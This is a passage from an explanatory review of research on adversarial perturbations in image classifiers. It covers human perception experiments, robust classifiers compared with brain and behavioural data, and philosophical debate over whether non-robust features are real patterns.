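A perturbation could cause mistakes just by degrading the picture. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped version has the same size and almost the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the animal. Two networks not used to make the perturbations chose the target class 57% to 89% of the time with the original versions. The flipped versions changed the networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

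People made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues later estimated the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The effect was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes. It didn't appear in everyone; for cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the original perturbations.

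Another condition tested whether the perturbations pushed people towards a particular class. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. The perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40/255. In all three groups of pictures, participants chose the target class more than half the time. This is better evidence than the extra mistakes, because degrading a picture of an aeroplane gives people no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". The preference was clear in quick answers but not in slow ones.

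Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people aren't fooled when they have time to look. The brain has many feedback connections, which the attacked networks lack, and using them may make people more robust. Or people who have time may be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations from the ones that fool networks without feedback.

### Comparing two pictures without a time limit

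The 2023 paper by Veerabadran and colleagues includes this study as its Experiment 1, so the two papers aren't independent evidence for the effect of brief glimpses. The later paper points out that the budget was unusually large, and that a choice between "cat" and "dog" doesn't show whether a perturbation makes the picture more like a cat or just less like a dog. (The aeroplane condition partly answers the second objection.) It also points out that the original perturbation might hide a dog's face when the flipped one doesn't. In a cat-and-dog version without a time limit, 50 people made errors on 13.5% of pictures with the original perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one, so hidden detail could explain part of the effect.

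In Experiments 2 to 4, the researchers avoided these problems by asking people to compare two versions of the same photograph. Both versions stayed on the screen until the person answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The photograph's visible content was the same in both, so it couldn't determine the answer. The researchers used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255 and computed the perturbations on six networks at once.

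In the table, "bias" is the percentage of the time that people chose the version the attack had pushed towards the class in question, minus 50. The figures are 95% intervals for all four budgets combined. "Cat" stands for several classes.

| Experiment | People | Versions compared | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 3 to 5 points |
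| 3 | 396 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | 389 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural, because both pictures show a cat. Only one class is involved, so hidden detail can't be a reason for choosing a different one. But one perturbation might sharpen the picture and the other blur it, and people might find the sharper cat more cat-like.

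Experiment 3 addresses this by comparing each perturbation with its left-right mirror image, which has the same size and the same amounts of coarse and fine detail. The left and right sides of a photograph also tend to be more alike than the top and bottom, so this control is stricter than the upside-down one. A perturbation may still be easier to see when it lines up with the photograph, and people did find the original version more distorted than the mirrored one. A further control experiment indicated that they weren't choosing images by how distorted they looked.

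Experiment 4 rules out distortion more directly. The same people saw the same kinds of pairs in alternating blocks, and were asked in some blocks which picture was more cat-like and in others which was more truck-like. They tended to choose one version for the first question and the other version for the second. A general preference for sharper, brighter or more distorted pictures would have led them to choose the same version for both. But these questions make little sense when both pictures show an omelette, so people may have interpreted them in different ways.

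The bias appeared in all three designs, which have different weaknesses, and for every class tested. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that a few unusual pictures caused the bias or that it was larger for more conspicuous perturbations. People made few mistakes when classifying a single picture, even at a budget of 16/255, so the perturbations hadn't visibly turned one object into another.

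### Two points against thirty-five

The bias grew with the budget, but people showed it even at 2/255. In Experiment 4, they chose the version matching the target on 52% of trials at that budget, while a network that the researchers hadn't used to compute the attack chose it on 85.3%. Chance is 50%, so the effect was about 2 percentage points for people and 35 for the network.

People's results match what we would see if the perturbation determined 4% of their choices and they made the rest at random. The equivalent figure for the network is 71%. Inattention explains a little of the difference, since people who aren't looking carefully choose at random. But the researchers excluded anyone who failed simple checks, such as choosing whether an ordinary cat or an ordinary dog looked more like a cat.

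An effect of 2 points is too small to detect in any one person. Each participant made 96 real choices. If these were evenly divided among the four budgets, there were 24 at each, and chance alone would typically move a person's score up or down by about 10 points. Averaging over 389 people reduces that variation to about half a point, which is why the researchers could detect the bias. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024), a public account of the work by Elsayed and Mozer, reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

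People therefore still call the picture a vase when a network confidently calls it a cat, but the perturbations have some effect on their choices. Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature doesn't mention people, so it doesn't require them to be unaffected.

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons why people are so much less sensitive to the perturbations than classifiers are. Human vision develops from far richer experience than a set of labelled photographs, and people use it for many purposes besides classification. People also see separate objects in three-dimensional space, and their visual cortex has feedback connections that ordinary classifiers lack. For each of these differences, the paper cites networks that became more robust when researchers made them more like human vision in that respect. The experiments with people don't test any of these reasons,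 but they make it unlikely that feedback removes the perturbations' influence entirely, since the bias persisted when people had unlimited time.

Both research teams worry that someone could subtly alter a politician's photograph to change how trustworthy they look, but nobody in these experiments judged trustworthiness. The 2 points come from a forced choice between two nearly identical pictures, which people rarely face outside a laboratory. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a weak effect can still be reliable across a large population.

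### What people may be responding to

Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks are sensitive to the same "higher-order statistics" of photographs, meaning regularities across many pixels that go beyond simple properties such as average brightness. They doubt that this is because networks resemble the brain. To test this, they repeated Experiment 4 with convolutional networks, whose design was partly inspired by the visual cortex, and with transformers, which were not. People chose the target version 51.5% of the time with the convolutional perturbations and 52.5% with the transformer perturbations, a difference too small to be reliable. If architecture isn't the reason, the most likely common factor is the photographs that people and networks learn from.

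A simpler possibility is that the perturbations contain slight visible hints of the target, such as a faint edge where a cat's ear would be. Experiment 5 fits this quite well. The researchers used each kind of network to perturb a photograph towards the same class, at a budget of 16/255, and asked 396 people which version looked more like that class. People clearly preferred the transformers' version. Its perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to favour whichever version had stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. Elsayed and colleagues had also noticed, without testing it, that their perturbations strengthened or broke up edges and altered textures.

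Such hints could still have influenced people who felt they were choosing arbitrarily, because a hint can be too weak to notice. The two explanations may also describe the same thing. A faint ear-like edge is a regularity of cat photographs, and networks may respond to it strongly and people weakly.

The more important question is whether the pattern people respond to is a non-robust feature. Goh showed that an attack also shifts robust features slightly towards the target class, and a side-by-side comparison is good at detecting slight shifts. Suppose each picture gives a person a noisy impression of how cat-like it is, and the person picks the picture that seems more cat-like. For them to pick the one perturbed towards "cat" 52% of the time, the two impressions need to differ on average by only 0.07 standard deviations of the noise. Someone who relied entirely on robust features, such as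 ear shape, could show that much bias.

The experiments therefore show that perturbations influence people, but not that people use non-robust features. A further experiment could test this with perturbations that strongly affect standard classifiers but leave the features of robust classifiers unchanged. If people still chose the target version more than half the time, they would probably be responding to something non-robust.

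### How far the result extends

The perturbations in these experiments were also far from typical. An attack on six networks at once favours changes that all six respond to, and people may respond to those changes as well. Veerabadran and colleagues also designed their perturbations to work when the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees, shrunk to half its size or shifted by up to a quarter of its width, so that differences between people's screens wouldn't matter. These requirements probably discard many patterns that depend on the exact position of each pixel, and would be especially likely to discard Nakkiran's single-network bugs.

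There is some evidence that using several networks matters, but it is weak. Elsayed and colleagues perturbed one picture of a cat using between one and ten networks, and the picture looked more like a dog as they used more networks. They judged this by eye and didn't use the picture in their experiment. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that perturbations computed on a standard network had almost no effect on people. However, its participants named what they saw instead of comparing two versions, so the study could easily have missed a bias of a few points.

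People don't necessarily agree with a label that many networks give an image. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 fooling images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives suited the picture. Adding more networks to an attack may remove patterns peculiar to one of them, but any pattern that all the networks share and people ignore will remain. The human results probably apply to only some of the patterns in perturbations, perhaps the ones closest to ordinary visible features.

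The blurring layer that imitates the eye seems to matter less. Elsayed and colleagues suspected, again from a single picture, that it helped their perturbations influence people. In the larger experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues didn't detect a clear increase in bias when they added it.

As of late 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the paired comparisons with perturbations from standard classifiers. The convolutional and transformer versions of Experiment 4 come closest, with about 380 new participants, but the same team ran them. Their biases of 1.5 and 2.5 points are smaller than the original 5 to 7. Each version used two networks instead of six, which is consistent with more networks giving a stronger effect, though the experiments may have differed in other ways too. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) changed picture credits and added missing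 references. The participants' responses are public, so other researchers can at least check the analysis.

Recent work has mostly used perturbations computed on robust classifiers, which affect people much more. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such studies. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) judged that 727 of 2,629 pictures that had fooled their robust classifier no longer clearly showed the labelled object. These results can't replace a repetition of Experiments 2 to 4, because adversarial training changes which patterns a classifier uses and therefore what its perturbations contain.

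## Whether classifiers trained to ignore these features see as people do

If non-robust features are the main difference between machine and human vision, a classifier that ignores them should see much as people do, responding to the same parts of a picture and agreeing with people about unusual pictures. Adversarial training only partly stops classifiers from using these features, so comparing the trained classifiers with people is a limited test of this prediction.

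### How robust the best classifiers are

Swin-L, a large adversarially trained transformer, is among the most robust ImageNet classifiers. On a sample of 1,000 photographs that Reznik and colleagues used, it classified 79.7% correctly without an attack and 62.3% under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The attack therefore changed the answer on about 22% of the photographs Swin-L had got right.

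RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack and records lower scores when someone finds a stronger attack. The table shows its top-ranked classifiers, with two older kinds of network for comparison.

| Classifier | L∞ budget | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
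| CIFAR-10, leader | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), leader | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, leader | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the newest entry on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The ImageNet leader is a Swin-L with an add-on called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. Its score may be slightly too high, because the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with the same add-on fell from 75.3% to 73.1% under a stronger attack.

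*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result from a classifier outside the leaderboard. The classifier is a transformer with a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion captioned web pictures. To reduce the computation, the team did most of the training on small pictures with a one-step attack, then finished with larger pictures and a three-step attack. The classifier reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record.

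Robust classifiers are still less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers with standard ones of the same design, and the robust ones scored 8.5 points lower on average. Even the best robust classifiers use some non-robust features, so a remaining difference from people could come from those features.

### Changes that people can recognise

The first sign that robust classifiers might see more like people do came from their gradients. A standard classifier's gradient usually looks like noise when shown as an image. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* reported that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers follow edges and other visible parts of the object. Large perturbations made with these gradients also begin to look like the target class. This makes sense because adversarial training penalises a classifier for changing its prediction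 in response to faint patterns. To change the prediction from "dog" to "cat", an attacker has to alter something more substantial, such as the shape of the head.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, tested a related effect on 25 people. For each of several classes, they searched for the picture that most strongly activated a network's output for that class, then asked people to choose among 12 categories. People recognised the pictures found for the robust network about as well as real photographs, but did relatively poorly on those found for the standard network. Both sets came from the same image generator, trained on natural pictures, which may have made all of them more recognisable but can't explain the difference between the networks.

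Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found a similar contrast with photographs in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). Relatively small perturbations computed on a standard network had almost no effect on people, but those computed on robust networks could strongly change which category people saw. This is good evidence that robust networks and people share some features, but it doesn't show that they agree about everything else.

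### Robust networks and the brain

In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty looked for the same contrast in brain data. They used existing scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. For each network, they fitted a formula that predicted activity in three brain regions from the network's internal activations. The regions respond mainly to faces, bodies and scenes, respectively.

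The 14 standard networks tested predicted the scans about equally well, but a perturbation too faint for people to notice could make a network predict a completely different response to a face. Perturbations that strongly affected one standard network's predictions had little effect on another's, so the networks had reached similar predictions in different ways. Robust networks' predictions were more stable, and the perturbations that affected them most were more similar from one network to another.

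McNeal and Ratan Murty then enlarged each perturbation until it changed the network's predicted response by a set amount. When they used a robust network to raise or lower the predicted response of the face region, the picture looked more or less face-like. Raising the predicted response of the scene region turned people into parts of the background. With standard networks, the pictures hardly seemed to change.

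Part of this contrast comes from the size of the perturbations. Standard networks needed much smaller ones to reach the set amount, and a tiny perturbation can't make a picture look more like a face, whatever network it comes from. Showing both kinds at the same size would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers also didn't scan anyone looking at the perturbed pictures, so the "brain-like" directions are predictions based on what each region is known to do. Reznik and colleagues cite later work by Prince and colleagues (2026) that tested such predictions in monkeys and found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over activity in the visual cortex than non-robust ones.

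Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared networks with monkeys on ordinary pictures and got a different result. They used recordings from 100 neurons in each of two monkeys as the animals looked at 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes. For each pair of classes, such as cars and planes, they found the combination of neural responses that best separated the two. This gave every picture a score for how car-like or plane-like it was. They calculated the same kind of score from a network's second-to-last layer.

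They then correlated the scores within each class. The correlation is high if the cars that seem most plane-like to a monkey also seem most plane-like to the network. After correcting for noise in the measurements, they got these averages:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
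| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks more like one another but not more like the monkeys. Lower accuracy doesn't seem to explain the lack of improvement. Among the standard networks, those with lower ImageNet accuracy were closer to the monkeys, so the robust networks might have been expected to match the monkeys slightly better.

Two monkeys are a small sample, and the pictures showed computer-generated objects on natural backgrounds. The result doesn't contradict the work on perturbations. McNeal and Ratan Murty studied how a response changes when one picture changes slightly, while Qian and colleagues studied how a network ranks many different pictures. A network could become more human-like in how it responds to slight changes without becoming more human-like in how it ranks pictures.

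### Pictures that a network can't tell apart

Adversarial training is meant to stop a network from changing its answer when people see no relevant change. A network can also make the opposite mistake and treat two pictures as equivalent when people see them as completely different. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for this second mistake using "model metamers", images that a network treats as equivalent to a natural image.

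To make a metamer of a cat photograph, researchers recorded the network's activations for the photograph at a chosen layer. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations at that layer. Later layers get their input only from that layer, so they also respond almost identically, and the network classifies the result as a cat. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they would also recognise a cat.

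Feather and colleagues showed the metamers to groups of about 20 people, who chose among 16 categories. People easily recognised metamers made from the early layers of standard networks, but did little better than guessing on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Self-supervised networks gave similar results, so the problem isn't specific to training with labels.

Non-robust features probably account for some of this. If a faint pattern can set many of a network's features to their "cat" values, the search can stop while the image still looks like noise. A robust network responds less to faint patterns, so the search has to make larger changes. Adversarial training did make the metamers easier to recognise for every network tested, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. But people still couldn't fully recognise the metamers from late layers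 of robust networks.

More robust networks didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 standard and adversarially trained networks, the rank correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between the standard and adversarially trained groups. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099). With so few networks, that result is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. Still, it suggests that a network's robustness score is a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers are.

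Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier. One smoothed its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on the first visual area of the brain. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the first version's metamers much more often, especially those from the middle layers.

Tausani and colleagues found another limit by searching for pictures that differed as much as possible from a reference picture but still got nearly the same output for the reference's class. They measured the difference in the pixels or in the activations of a middle or late layer. Maximising the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in the middle layer changed texture and colour, and maximising it in the late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

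People recognised the robust network's pictures more often than the standard network's in all three cases, but the advantage shrank in the deeper layers. This decline may depend on the kind of adversarial training. The network in the human experiment was trained against L2 perturbations. Tausani and colleagues used one trained against L∞ perturbations, tested the pictures on other networks instead of people, and found no such decline.

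### Pictures on which robust classifiers disagree

Metamers start as noise, so they can be strange in ways that matter little in practice. Reznik and colleagues (November 2026) instead looked for object-like pictures that two robust classifiers labeled differently. They used two transformers, Swin-L and ViT-B, and two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L.

Each picture was designed to make two classifiers give different answers, such as "lion" from one and "race car" from the other. An image generator trained on ImageNet produced candidates, and a search program adjusted the generator's input to make both classifiers confident in their assigned answers. With eight classes and every pairing of the four classifiers, this gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each chose between the two classes for 168 pictures, so every picture received ten judgments.

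The four robust classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. These scores don't measure how human-like the classifiers are as a group, because their average had to be 50%, the same as guessing would give. People chose between two classifiers' labels for each picture. If one label was "lion" and the other "race car", a person who picked either agreed with exactly one classifier, and each classifier took part in the same number of pictures.

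The individual scores could still have differed. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who saw as one of the classifiers did, that classifier scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. The real scores were 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B, so none was much higher than the others. The scores also stayed near 50% on pictures where all ten people agreed, but much the same arithmetic applies there.

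Another 17 robust classifiers give a better measure, because Reznik and colleagues hadn't used them to make the pictures and nothing forced their average to be 50%. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%. These classifiers share something with people, but their average agreement with a person exceeds the 50% expected from guessing by only a little over half as much as another person's does.

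The pictures are deliberately difficult for this kind of classifier. Some of the 17 classifiers have designs similar to the four that Reznik and colleagues used, and may share their weaknesses. Agreement on ordinary photographs would presumably be higher. The experiment included no standard classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought the robust ones closer to people. Golan and colleagues (2020) had earlier found that, on small pictures, people tended to side with the robust classifier when it disagreed with a standard one.

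These results suggest that adversarial training narrows the gap between classifiers and people but doesn't close it. The non-robust features that robust classifiers still use could explain some of the remaining gap. But if they explained most of it, more robust classifiers should agree with people more, and Reznik and colleagues found no such trend. Accuracy under AutoAttack among the 17 classifiers ranged only from 38.8% to 61.4%, so the results don't show how closely a much more robust classifier would agree with people.

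Reznik and colleagues' simpler explanation is that adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer the same within a small distance of each training photograph, but doesn't determine where the boundary between lions and race cars lies farther away. Two classifiers can therefore learn this equally well and still disagree about a picture that doesn't closely resemble either class. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to learn what pictures of each class look like, as image generators do, but nobody has tested this on their pictures.

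### When the perturbation changes what people see

Robustness scores also rely on the assumption that a perturbation within the budget never changes the correct answer, which isn't always true. Suppose a grey object has a brightness of 120 on the 0–255 scale and its background has a brightness of 130. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can raise the object to 128 and lower the background to 122, making the object lighter than its background instead of darker. In a small, low-contrast picture, changes like this could erase a visible edge or create a new one.

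*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two examples of attacks on a classifier that combines predictions from many layers of a network. Both kept every change within 8/255. One changed the classifier's answer from "house" to "road", and the other from "sea" to "mountain". When Fort showed the altered pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible classes, most people gave the same wrong answers as the classifier.

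This informal demonstration used two selected pictures, so it can't show how often such changes occur. Fort's preliminary estimate of the classifier's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 was just over 20%, about half the score of the RobustBench leader, yet people made at least some of the same errors.

Bartoldson and colleagues give a larger count for the classifier that leads the CIFAR-10 table. They judged 727 of the attacked pictures unclear. Some may have been unclear before the attack, but the benchmark, which uses 10,000 test pictures, counts all 727 as the classifier's mistakes. A classifier that saw these pictures exactly as Bartoldson and colleagues did would lose up to 7 percentage points of accuracy on them, and an attack designed for that classifier might produce more unclear pictures.

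A score of 100% may therefore be the wrong goal. To reach it, a classifier would have to keep labeling an image "house" after a permitted perturbation had made people see a road. It would need to ignore some changes that people notice and use, which is the kind of mistake that metamers reveal.

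## Whether a pattern that predicts is a real pattern

Standard classifiers use non-robust features and do well on new photographs, usually better than robust classifiers, which mostly ignore those features. Whether standard classifiers have therefore found real patterns in the world that people miss depends on what makes a pattern real. Philosophers took up that question long before researchers studied adversarial images.

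### A shorter description than the raw data

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asked whether beliefs are real or just a convenient fiction for predicting what people will do. Dennett began with a simpler example, a frame of ten rows of ninety dots. A program filled each row with ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produced five black squares. It then added random noise that spoiled some of the dots.

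Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule plus a list of exceptions can take fewer. With the most efficient code, the exceptions take about 420 bits if a tenth of the dots are wrong and 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong, they take the full 900, so the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People needn't be able to see the pattern either. Dennett points out that creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns we can't see.

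Non-robust features seem to pass this test. In the earlier example, 10,000 pixels are each very slightly brighter in cat pictures than in dog pictures. Without a rule, recording each label takes one bit. A one-line rule based on the pixels' average brightness gives the right label 99.997% of the time, so it can replace almost the whole list of labels. Even if some pixels were brighter for cats and others darker, recording which were which would take only 10,000 bits, so the rule would still be shorter than the list after about 10,000 photographs.

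Real networks are a harder case. Sending a CIFAR-10 label takes 3.32 bits, or at most 2.77 if the receiver has a network that is right 43.7% of the time, as in the fixed-target experiment. But the receiver also needs the network, and a ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights. Even at one bit per weight, it would take over 36 million photographs for the bits saved on labels to match the size of the network, and CIFAR-10 has only 60,000. The pattern may have a much shorter description than the network that detects it, although nobody has written one down. There are also far more photographs of cats in the world than in CIFAR-10, so non-robust features probably still count as real patterns.

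The criterion excludes some things that networks learn. When Kumano and colleagues gave random labels to images of noise, a network memorised the labels, and a second network learned them from the first network's perturbations. No rule for those labels is shorter than the list itself, so the data contained no pattern.

Dennett also allows two people to profit from different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using a simple rule and accepts a lot of errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he does more work and makes fewer errors. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to call either of them wrong. In the earlier example, a person might rely on a robust feature that is right 95% of the time, while a classifier relies on the pixel average. The classifier does better until someone attacks the pictures, after which the person does better.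 Dennett counts the danger of errors as a reason to prefer one pattern over another, but that doesn't make the other pattern unreal.

This test is easy to pass, however. If every cat in a dataset had been photographed through the same scratched lens, the scratch would shorten the list of labels too. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be enough to interpret the system that way. The pixel average would pass easily, but a feature that only a 50-layer network can detect might not. A short program could also detect the scratch, so this criterion doesn't distinguish features of cats from effects of the camera.

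### Green, grue and the patterns that carry over

The philosopher McAllister notes that Dennett had a second way to tell real patterns from spurious ones, which was to check whether a pattern carries over to new cases (its projectability). Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that non-robust features reopen an old problem about projectability.

The problem comes from Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before a certain future date and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds will be blue after the date. Mentioning a date in its definition doesn't disqualify grue, because someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date, green afterwards) could define green as "grue before the date and bleen afterwards".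 Goodman concluded that we favour green only because the word is entrenched in how we classify things, which may be a historical accident.

W. V. Quine argued that green things look alike to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive, and that this gives us some reason to trust the similarities that strike us. Buckner points out that this argument supports relying on our own sense of similarity but doesn't show that every other way of grouping things will fail. Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually discard that sense and keep whatever predicted best.

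Neural networks have no such ancestry, so they may have found other predicates that support induction. Buckner speculates that this helps explain AlphaFold, the program that predicts how proteins fold. It may use "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole protein chain, which people can't grasp. Buckner offers this only for the sake of argument, and nobody has shown that the fingerprints resemble non-robust features in images.

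The evidence is better for photographs. Networks trained on the relabelled pictures also did well on CIFAR-10.1, which contains photographs that neither network was trained on. But predictions using grue also hold for new emeralds until the date arrives. For non-robust features, a change in the source or quality of the pictures can have the same effect as the date. On most of Mouton and colleagues' blurred or compressed medical images, non-robust features predicted little better than guessing. These features support induction between batches of similar images, but often not much further.

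Buckner's argument also has a gap, because Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to people, and so outside the similarities that evolution gave us. Ilyas and colleagues use the term to mean only that a perturbation within the budget can destroy the feature's usefulness. Their definition leaves open whether people naturally use these features. The behavioural experiments are fairly good evidence that they don't, since perturbations that controlled a network's choices moved people's choices by only about two percentage points.

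### Lens flares and feathers

In much of the debate about adversarial perturbations, people have assumed that whatever a network responds to is either signal or noise. Buckner adds a third category, artifacts, which are patterns that help prediction but that the instrument or the processing partly creates.

For example, when the sun shines into a camera, lens flare adds rings and streaks of light to the photograph. These help to locate the sun and judge how bright it was, so they aren't noise. But there were no rings in the sky, and their appearance depends on the lens as much as on the sun. A mathematical example is closer to what networks do. If you build a signal with a sudden jump by adding smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump, however many waves you add. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height.

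A pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Some birds have four kinds of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, while most people have three. A patch of feathers that looks plain and dark to us may look vivid to a bird choosing a mate. The colours the bird sees are as much a property of the feathers as the colours we see.

So a non-robust feature could be like the flare or like the feathers, and we can't tell which from test accuracy, because both are predictive. Buckner adds that the answer depends partly on what we want. A flare helps someone estimate the sun's position but hinders someone counting objects in the sky, and a filmmaker may include flares on purpose, as J. J. Abrams did in *Star Trek*.

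Artifacts in image classification could arise in at least two places. One is the camera and any processing of the file before training, such as compression and shrinking to 32 × 32 pixels. Any network can learn patterns that arise there because they are in the pictures. The other is the network's own processing, and patterns that arise there are not in ordinary pictures.

### Buckner's tests

Buckner proposes three ways to identify artifacts: find their causes, check whether different methods agree, and see whether intervening on the pattern has effects.

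Finding the cause has worked for networks that generate images. Early ones left a faint checkerboard in their pictures. Researchers traced it to the step size the network used to enlarge images, and removed most of it by enlarging them another way. In classifiers, the known causes, such as wrong labels in the training data, mostly produce bugs. Nobody has traced a useful non-robust feature to a particular design choice and removed it as cleanly as the checkerboard.

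Buckner suggests starting with the two types of useful, non-robust feature that Goh constructed. He thinks a mature science might want to keep ensembles of weak correlations but could drop containments, because the robust feature inside a containment always does better without the added noise. (Buckner describes an ensemble as robust, but Goh built it as an example of a useful feature that isn't.) A containment is rather like grue, a sound predicate with something arbitrary attached. Containments can't explain the fixed-target result, which leaves ensembles, the type Buckner would be inclined to keep.

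The practice of checking whether different methods agree comes from sociology, where no single survey method is fully reliable. If quite different methods give the same answer, that answer is less likely to be a product of any one of them. Non-robust features have mixed results on this test because they carry over between network designs much better than between training methods. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* concludes from this that these features are shortcuts.

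That seems too quick, because disagreement is weak evidence of an artifact. Most people would fail to confirm the bird's extra colour, even though it would be in the feathers. Agreement can also mislead, since ten networks that learn from pictures taken through the same scratched lens may all learn the scratch. To triangulate properly, researchers would have to vary the cameras and the way the pictures were collected, as well as the networks. Buckner also warns that we won't know what to vary until we know which design choices produce which features.

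Buckner's third test is whether intervening on the pattern changes what it predicts. While living in Germany, Buckner got visual migraines only when cycling through a particular forest, where sunlight flickered between the trees. The migraines' shimmering patterns predicted the forest perfectly, but medicine that stopped them would not have changed the forest. But if scientists could produce a chosen protein fold by altering the fingerprint, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is not just an artifact. Buckner admits that the test may be too strict for some sciences, which accept patterns that hold in many situations.

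### Patterns in pictures and patterns in cats

An adversarial attack is an intervention that adds a pattern to an image, and it is very effective at changing the classifier's answer. But it changes only that answer, so a dog with the cat pattern painted on it is still a dog.

Attaching convincing cat ears to a dog doesn't make it a cat, because being a cat causes an animal to have such ears and not the reverse. For the same reason, the failure of an added pattern to turn a dog into a cat doesn't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that the pattern has nothing to do with cats. A better test would change the animal or the camera and check whether the pattern changes. Researchers could photograph the same cats before and after clipping their fur, then with several cameras and at several levels of compression. The pattern would belong to cats if it disappeared with the fur, and would be an artifact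 of photography if it disappeared when the camera changed.

We can't make this distinction from the relabelling experiments, because they begin with finished photographs. They show that a pattern occurs in photographs labelled "cat", but not why. The pattern might be the texture of fur, the soft background of a close-up pet photograph, or a trace of how someone collected and shrank the files. Any of these would predict the label on a test set gathered in the same way, and would pass Dennett's criterion. CIFAR-10.1 is evidence that the pattern isn't just a quirk of one test set, but its photographs resemble the originals too closely to rule out the other explanations.

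Asking whether the pattern is real combines at least two questions. There is strong evidence that non-robust features are real patterns in photographs, but much weaker evidence that they are patterns in the cats themselves. The answer to the second question may also differ from one feature to another.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Another way to argue that a pattern is real is to show that any good learner would find it. Transfer shows some convergence, since separately trained networks often give a perturbed image of a dog the same wrong label. But people hardly use the patterns behind these shared errors, so the convergence doesn't establish that networks share our concepts.

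John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that most good learners will end up using the same patterns. To predict what a gear will do to the rest of a machine, you need the angle it has turned through, not the positions of its atoms. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, most of the world is like this. According to *The Pragmascope Idea*, parts of the world affect distant parts through fairly simple summaries, and many kinds of learner come to use subsets of those summaries. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are also roughly the concepts people use, such as "tree" or "cat".

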